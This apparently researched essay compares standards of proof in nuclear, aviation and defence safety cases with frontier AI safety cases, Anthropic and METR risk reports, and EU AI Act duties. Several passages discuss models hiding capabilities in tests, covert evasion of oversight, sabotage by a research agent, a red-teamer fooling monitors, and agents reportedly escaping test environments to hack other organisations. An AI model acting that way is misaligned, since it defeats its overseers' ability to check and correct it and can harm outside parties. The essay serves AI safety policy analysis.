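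The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical Criteria* for Yucca Mountain still require both natural and engineered barriers. The Department of Energy, which would build the repository, must identify the important barriers, describe what each can do and give the technical basis for this. It must also calculate the radiation dose to a hypothetical person living nearby, allowing for uncertainty about how the barriers will behave. The dose limit is 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, but no individual barrier has to reach a numerical minimum. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) added a limit of 100 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years after disposal, and the NRC adopted the change in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

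Neither rule requires certainty, and both state that proof about the distant future "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The older rule requires "reasonable assurance" and the newer one "reasonable expectation", but neither gives a probability for its term.

### The case for keeping the floors

Some commenters on the Yucca Mountain rule wanted the NRC to keep a numerical limit for each barrier, arguing that relying on a calculation of one overall result would protect the public less. The NRC replied in *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001) that estimates for single barriers have many of the same uncertainties as estimates for the whole system. It also said it knew of no scientific basis for setting a limit on one barrier without considering the others.

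The NRC's first reply is also a reason to doubt the calculation for the whole repository. If the same gaps in knowledge affect both kinds of estimate, that calculation is not trustworthy either. A separate requirement is most useful when someone can check it without relying on the larger calculation, for example by dating the groundwater or by corroding samples of the container metal in a laboratory.

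Nevada sued the NRC, arguing that a law requiring "multiple barriers" meant little if no barrier had to provide any particular amount of protection. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 2004. In its opinion, reproduced on the legal website Justia, the court found that Congress had not specified how much each barrier must contribute, so the NRC could decide, and that the NRC had adequately explained its change of approach. The court ruled that the NRC's choice was lawful but did not decide whether it was safer. There is no operating experience to judge this by, because the repository never opened, and even if it had, its performance would take thousands of years to observe.

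The NRC has continued to move towards judging whole sites. In June 2026 it proposed letting low-level waste disposal sites use site-specific risk analyses to accept a wider range of material (NRC, 2026).

An AI regulator today is closer to the NRC's position in 1983 than in 2001. It has no mature method for calculating how likely a released model is to cause serious harm, which is a good reason to set floors. But the NRC chose the figures for its floors before anyone had studied a real site in detail, and they turned out to be poor measures of safety. An AI regulator should expect some of its floors to be wrong, and should be able to change one when the developer shows that the whole system is safe without it.

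### Dividing up a target for the whole aircraft

Aircraft regulators also set limits for separate parts of a system, but they derived them from a target for the whole aircraft. Sassofia (2024), a company that trains aviation staff, explains the reasoning behind Europe's rules for large aeroplanes. The target was that failures of an aeroplane's systems should cause no more than one catastrophe in every 10 million flight hours. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that target without analysing all of its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as a complete loss of hydraulic power. They gave each an equal share of the target:

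- 1 in 10 million per flight hour ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

This is the sum of doubts in reverse, so it works whether or not the failures are independent. But it does depend on the number of failure conditions:

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Highest total rate if each meets its limit | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million hours | One-tenth |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | Equal |
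| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours | Ten times as high |

An aeroplane with 1,000 such conditions could still meet the target if most of them were much rarer than the limit allows. Overlooking a condition is more serious, because nobody checks it against the limit. If engineers miss one that occurs once in a million flight hours, it alone will cause ten times as many catastrophes as the target allows.

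The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same calculation and says that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over crowded areas. Regulators assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions when they set the figure for aeroplanes, but these aircraft may have many more or many fewer.

No manufacturer can test an aeroplane for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The true rate is far higher if one event can disable all three, as happened in 1989 when an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight.

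Regulators therefore don't rely on the probability alone. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guide, lists design techniques such as backup systems and warns that using only one of them is "seldom adequate". American rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this "no-single-failure requirement" even to structural parts within a system.

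An AI regulator could divide the doubt it permits in the same way, for example by allowing 1% for each of the five claims in the cyberattack case. But aircraft engineers have records of how often parts fail and long experience of how aeroplanes crash. For a new AI model, the 1% would be little more than a reviewer's guess, and the greatest danger might come from something that none of the five claims covers.

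The no-single-failure requirement is easier to apply to AI because it does not need a failure rate. A reviewer can ask whether the developer would still have good reason to expect no serious harm if any one claim were false. The cyberattack case fails this test because all five claims are necessary and the developer has no second argument.

### Small changes to nuclear reactors

For changes to reactors that already have a licence, the NRC combines fixed principles with an overall judgement. An owner might want to test a pump less often, for example. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, gives five principles for such a change:

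1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. The plant keeps its defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on one of them.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Under the fourth principle, the guide treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year in the chance of damage to the reactor core as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and would not normally consider a larger one. The owner has to address all five principles, and the NRC then weighs the evidence on them together. An owner with a low risk estimate must still keep defence in depth, which protects the public if the estimate is wrong.

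On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules. One part concerns the changes that owners may make without asking the NRC first. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed it in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change would have to meet these limits, and the plant would also have to keep adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins:

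| Yearly chance of | Increase from one change | Total for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reactor core | Below 5 in 10 million | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| A large, early release of radioactive material | Below 5 in 100 million | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The limit on the total matters because small increases add up. If a plant started with a yearly chance of core damage of 2 in 100,000, about 160 changes could each pass the limit for a single change before that chance reached 1 in 10,000. Without the limit on the total, the owner could keep making changes indefinitely. An AI developer could add risk in the same way through a series of updates if the regulator compared each version only with the one before.

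The NRC had not finished this revision by late October. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported on 22 October that another rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under a 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing. That rule lets companies support a licence application with test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Regulators could reasonably ask the same of an AI developer that relies on tests of an earlier model.

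The ACRS generally supported the July proposal but objected to the draft guidance's claim that any reactor complying with existing regulations would automatically have adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC had written the regulations with them in mind. It did not think the claim was evident for new designs with different coolants and little operating experience, and suggested a separate assessment for them.

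Frontier AI models resemble the new designs in this respect. A list of requirements based on the failures of earlier models may omit how a new one would fail. The risk limits are also hard to apply to AI, because they depend on decades of data about equipment failures. But a regulator could require layers of protection, generous test margins and monitoring after release without knowing how often any of them would fail.

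### A safety case with hazards left open

An overall judgement is worth little if the people making it have not checked the parts. In 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire after refuelling in the air and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case should have dealt with this danger.

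BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. According to Haddon-Cave's report, the company presented its work to the ministry as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not reveal the scale of these gaps. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the company's reports. The ministry's project team later classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the duct as "tolerable".

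A rule that every hazard must be closed before acceptance would have exposed the problem in 2004, if anyone had checked the list. But it might not have prevented the accident, because the project team eventually rated the fatal hazard acceptable. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that can approve each hazard separately as easily as they can approve the whole case.

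Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence as support for that conclusion. Leveson thinks they should try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bias can affect any assessment, and that a written argument at least gives other people something to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby's method also requires reviewers to search for defeaters. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on someone doing the search. Neither the written argument nor the independent adviser helped for the Nimrod.

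Almost all of this precedent applies to AI, because the failures were not caused by unknown probabilities. A regulator can require its reviewers to record what they read and how they resolved each hazard, and can refuse any safety case that leaves hazards unresolved.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Even regulators with plenty of data face dangers they cannot quantify. The FAA exempts equipment such as emergency lighting and escape slides from its usual probability analysis, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. It requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

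The rules for Yucca Mountain address the risk that people in the distant future might drill into the repository by accident. The National Academy of Sciences found that nobody could scientifically predict how likely this was, so the regulators told the Department of Energy to assume that it happens. In the department's calculation, a drill goes through a waste container and water carries radioactive material down the hole. The resulting dose must stay within a set limit.

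An AI regulator could treat some unknowns the same way. In the cyberattack case, nobody may be able to estimate how likely it is that the model recognised its tests and hid its ability. The regulator could tell the developer to assume that it did, and to show that the remaining safeguards would stop a beginner from carrying out a damaging attack.

This tests only the failure that the regulator has chosen to assume. The NRC recorded that some commenters on the Yucca Mountain rule pointed out that anyone exploring for minerals would probably drill more than one hole.

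## What do frontier AI safety case proposals and developers' reports do?

Most proposals for frontier AI safety cases apply the standard of proof to the conclusion but leave others to decide how high that standard should be. Developers do much the same in their own documents, using words such as "low" and "manageable". Neither usually sets a threshold for individual claims. Whether the standard applies to each claim or to the conclusion matters in practice, because outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have disputed important supporting claims and still agreed with the conclusion.

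### Proposals from 2024

The framework that Clymer and colleagues published in 2024 has six steps. The developer:

1. describes the proposed release and the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model;
2. lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable;
3. justifies its assumptions about the setting;
4. divides the system into subsystems;
5. assesses the risk from each subsystem alone;
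6. assesses the risk from all of them together.

The last step can catch failures that the fifth misses. In the cyberattack example, suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks attack code for unverified users, and a sign-up check that decides who is verified. Both may work as designed, but an attacker who buys a verified account gets past both. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to set an acceptable probability for each unacceptable outcome, so their standard applies to the whole case. The subsystem assessments contribute to that judgement but have no thresholds of their own.

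Clymer and colleagues also suggest turning safety case arguments into hard standards over time. These standards would add requirements for particular claims, such as that a model must fail a certain set of tasks. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is supposed to be flexible and specific to its context, and that fixed rules defeat this purpose. Their objection is strong if meeting the rules replaces making the argument, but much weaker if the developer has to do both.

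Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state their confidence in each claim and in the conclusion, but set no minimum. Many companies have a safety framework, a company-wide plan that lists dangerous capabilities and the level at which each would require more safeguards. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer that shows it has followed its framework has not yet made a safety case, because it must also explain why a model below those levels is safe enough. Developers easily leave out this claim, which is claim 4 in the cyberattack case.

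The published template that the cyberattack case resembles, by Goemans and colleagues, dates from late 2024. It supports its top claim, that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, in four stages:

- **Risk models:** the developer identifies the ways in which the system could contribute to serious cyber harm.
- **Proxy tasks:** it chooses tasks that stand in for those harms, so that a system that cannot do the tasks should not be able to cause the harms.
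- **Test settings:** it decides which tools, prompts and attempts will give the system a fair chance to show what it can do.
- **Results:** it shows that the system failed the tasks.

A mistake at any stage can undermine the conclusion. The template does not specify how sure a reviewer must be that the risk models are complete or that the tasks are good substitutes, so Barrett and colleagues had to supply their own figures to calculate confidence in it. Two reviewers could therefore fill in the same template, agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the case passes.

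### The UK institute's later work

Hilton and colleagues, who worked at AISI, argued in 2025 that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of their safety promises to governments. They also listed open questions, two of which Feakins and colleagues mention: which notation to use and what the top claim should be. Regulators would need to settle the second before they could agree on how strongly the top claim must be proved.

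Another sketch from the institute in 2025 concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's work. The argument has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
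3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

All four claims are necessary, and the fourth also affects how strict the others must be. If other people repeat every important experiment, the company can tolerate many false results, and "mostly honest" can mean honest nine times out of ten, but it has to mean something much stricter if one false result could do irreversible damage. A regulator therefore can't decide whether claim 2 is good enough until it has read claim 4. The sketch describes itself as an argument that could become convincing if researchers solved several open problems, not a case that anyone could submit now.

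### Evidence from the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most AI safety cases argue a system is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. Engineers in other industries start working on safety much earlier. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its manufacturer made throughout development, and firing birds at it before approval provides only part of the evidence.

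Feakins and colleagues point out that Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment decisions and treat a safety case as applying to a limited "deployment window". Hilton and colleagues discuss earlier stages, but propose separate cases for some of them, such as pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Feakins and colleagues think separate cases lose the connections between stages. For example, a choice made in pretraining may determine which safeguards the developer needs after release.

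Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers the danger that the model deceives its developers and the danger that it helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the developer has to present controls that apply during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

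This kind of evidence could fill a serious gap in the cyberattack case. If the developer had removed most material about hacking from the training data, that would be a second reason to expect low ability, and it would hold whether or not the model recognised its tests.

The criticism fits some newer assessments less well, because they are not tied to a release. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, covers AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot. An internal agent can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it, so a safety case that begins with that decision would come too late to address the harm.

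### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model and before some large internal deployments. The review has to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level, which is a qualitative standard for the case as a whole.

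But the review depends on first judging a single claim, that the model has reached the level. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks both levels for AI research and development (R&D) as "CCL not reached". If such a finding is wrong, the company may never review the rest of the argument. A regulator that relied on this system would therefore need a standard of proof for "not reached" as well as for the safety case.

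The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reads reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. The group has to judge whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which is again an overall judgement made without a figure.

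In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), internal tests had found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, and the model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Crossing that one threshold was enough to pause this work, which can be reasonable even if staying below it would not be enough for approval.

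Feakins and colleagues point out that developers set these levels themselves under voluntary commitments. A developer can therefore both change a level and judge whether its model has reached it.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to full safety cases. The first was a 2025 pilot about sabotage by the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The company now publishes a broader report every three to six months.

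Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic makes eight main claims about it:

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
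| 3 | Models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's threat modelling covers enough | Sufficient |
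| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

"Covert capabilities" are abilities to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Pervasive misalignment would appear across many situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones.

Not every one of these claims needs to be nearly certain. Claim 6 is weak, but it matters only if claim 3 is wrong. If there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 60% chance that Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe in that case, then the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. A regulator that required 95% confidence in every claim would reject the report because of claim 6, even though claim 3 is likely enough to keep this risk small.

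Claim 1 has only one row, but it also affects the other claims, because much of the evidence for them is that Anthropic looked for serious misalignment and did not find it. If models can hide their misbehaviour, claims 3, 4 and 5 all become weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its analysis.

Verbal judgements are also hard to combine. Claims 2, 4 and 8 each describe a different part of the risk as low. If "low" meant a chance of catastrophe below 1%, three parts at 0.9% each would add up to as much as 2.7%. The opposite problem arises within claim 5. To argue that it could stop reversible harm from its internal use of models, Anthropic relies on four steps:

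- a model that tries to cause harm will probably try many times;
- many of those attempts will probably happen where the company is monitoring;
- the company will probably detect at least one;
- it will then probably be able to prevent the harm.

If "probably" means that each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%, which is too low to support Anthropic's conclusion that mitigation is likely. If it means 95%, the chance is about 81%, which is high enough to support that conclusion.

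Outside testing provides some evidence about the third step. A researcher from METR (2026) spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Someone who assessed only whether the monitors could be fooled would have judged the step too harshly. The defence depends on both the monitors and models' need to plan in writing, so it would weaken if models learned to plan such attacks without writing anything down.

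Anthropic also gives an overall assessment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These labels describe the amount of risk, but a regulator would also need to know how confident Anthropic is in them.

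### A weak argument for an acceptable conclusion

The clearest example of a claim-by-claim review concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. The most capable model covered in that section was Claude Opus 4.6.

METR picked out five claims and rated each for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. These are its ratings for reasoning and agreement, from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*:

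| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this or a less capable Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
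| Anthropic will need fuller reports if it becomes less confident about Opus 4.6's inability | Sufficient | Agrees |

The second claim is the step from what the model can do to how much risk it poses. METR had two objections. First, Anthropic had mainly studied AI research and treated it as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, with evidence comparing the fields. Second, METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Models might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, and that could be enough to create the danger Anthropic had described.

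The evidence for the first claim was also thin. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

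An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. So the answer meets only something like the preponderance standard (more likely than not), but the conclusion is that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The company explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped this criticism from the updated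 review, which the table follows, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and several months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the report.

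Whether Anthropic's case passes therefore depends on what a regulator requires. If the regulator judges it claim by claim, the case fails because METR was uncertain about a necessary step. It probably also fails if the regulator judges the whole argument but considers only what the developer submitted. It passes only if the regulator judges the conclusion on everything known by May, and much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR was reviewing a published report, not deciding on a release. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and the answers might have strengthened Anthropic's argument.

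### A disputed threshold

The same disagreement arose over the August report. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D was AI progress at twice its pace before AI sped up the work. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic believed it had not reached this point, though with less confidence than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

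These two judgements are compatible because a model can cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high. A regulator looking only at the overall risk would see no disagreement between Anthropic and METR, but one that used the threshold to trigger stronger safeguards would need to decide how sure Anthropic must be that its models are below it. If the developer has the burden of proof, a plausible crossing might be enough to trigger the safeguards.

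METR had far more access for this review than for the February one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wanted evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does and to be independent, for instance by holding no equity in the company.

Outsiders may still be unable to check a review when the reviewers are given more access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust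 METR's interpretation of evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

A separate review of the August report's misalignment section had a much narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so by publication. A regulator that relies on outside reviews would need to know what the reviewers saw, who chose them and who could have stopped them from publishing.

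### Does writing a safety case distort reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should not write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. His worry resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias.

Anthropic's survey shows how such a bias could enter before anyone writes the argument. Anthropic told respondents at the start that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought that the wording and the follow-ups could both have made the model look less capable. It found no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, though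 it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. There is no proof that the survey's purpose changed its result, but the survey's design would have made such a change hard to notice.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a bad version of safety cases. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for this version, in which a company writes a document to approve a decision it has already made. In a proper safety case, they argue, the developer identifies dangers from the start and collects evidence about them throughout development, so evidence and argument do not compete. The reply is persuasive about how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt could answer that AI developers under commercial pressure are likely to write the bad version.

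Buhl and colleagues give a different reason for writing the argument down, which is that it makes mistakes easier to find. METR's review supports this. METR could question Anthropic's inference from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk" because Anthropic had stated it, though METR had to pick out the main claims itself. Test results and survey answers alone would not have revealed that inference.

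A developer could keep this advantage and still answer part of Greenblatt's objection. People who do not have to write the safety case could choose the survey's questions, answer options and follow-up rules before anyone sees a result. In Anthropic's survey, a fair rule would have been to contact all 16 employees, including the 11 whose first answers suggested that the model was safe.

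## What does the law on frontier AI require today?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers that follow its code of practice must decide whether each serious risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and give a regulator their reasons. The American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

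### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the relevant provision, lists four duties. The company must:

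- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

Article 55 puts the burden of proof on the company, but does not specify how far the company must reduce a risk or how sure anyone must be that it has done so. A company can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. A company that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company also bears the burden if it thinks the duties should not apply to it. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a company whose model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, such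 as the amount of computing used in training, can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no such risk.

Most leading Western developers have signed the code. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

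### Each risk and the overall risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a signatory should decide whether to go ahead with a model. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. For each of the four, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that both "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable.

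The second test matters because risks add up. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of severe harm from each of the four risks, the total chance could be as high as 4%. One risk can also make another worse. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it also evades human control.

But the Code requires acceptance criteria only for the separate risks. For the overall risk, the developer has to describe how it will use those criteria, or others, and justify its method. It might write that the overall risk is acceptable whenever every separate risk is, in which case the second test would add nothing to the first. A regulator could reasonably object that this method ignores the difference between 1% and 4%, but the Code contains no figure or formula that would settle the disagreement.

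A risk is also different from a supporting claim. The whole cyberattack case concerns one of the Code's four risks, and its five claims all support a single finding that this risk is acceptable. None of the five has to reach a threshold of proof, but the Code does set quality standards for the testing behind them. For instance, tests must have "external validity", meaning their results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This requirement is close to claim 1, that the tests cover the right kinds of help, and claim 4, that a low score means no material help.

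### The safety margin

The nearest thing to a standard of proof in the Code is its safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the risk may grow, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them.

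The first two are the doubts about claims 5 and 2 of the cyberattack case. Suppose the danger line is a score of 60 and the model scores 50. Poor prompts may have lowered its score by 8 points, and new tools may add 7 before the next assessment. Allowing for either one alone leaves the score below the line, at 58 or 57, but allowing for both raises it to 65. The Code requires the developer to take both doubts into account but doesn't specify how to combine them. A developer that checked them one at a time would conclude that the model was safe.

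Samwald and colleagues also suggest that the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. This is sensible, because a developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models should leave more room for error. But the developer chooses the size of the margin, and it may describe the risk itself in words such as "moderate". Two developers with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions, and both could plausibly say they had followed the Code.

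### What the regulator receives

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report must contain:

- "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators;
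- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model.

Together these come close to a safety case. They include a top claim, an argument and evidence, and under the second item, the developer names some defeaters in advance. The developer must update the report if one of those defeaters comes true, after a serious incident, or whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something else has materially undermined the justification. It must therefore reopen the argument on much less proof than refuting it would take.

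The AI Office does not have to agree before a model is released. It normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. An interim version must contain the justification but can leave out the test results, so the AI Office may have the argument without most of the evidence for about three weeks after a release.

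A developer can do less under the Code if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it does not have to publish a summary of its report or give outside evaluators access to the model after release. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This reverses the usual presumption in a safety case, because the older model counts as safe until someone has a reason to think otherwise.

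### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that full enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

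Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also test a model itself when the company's information is not enough to judge whether it has complied, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. A vague Model Report could therefore lead to an official evaluation.

The European Commission needs some proof of its own to impose further safeguards. Under *Article 93*, it may request them only when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A concern can be serious without being more likely than not to prove right. A well-supported 5% chance of a catastrophe would surely qualify. Oddly, the article does not apply this test to the stronger step of restricting or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

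Nobody yet knows how the Commission will apply these words to a developer's safety argument. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the rules' first test. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. But in early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

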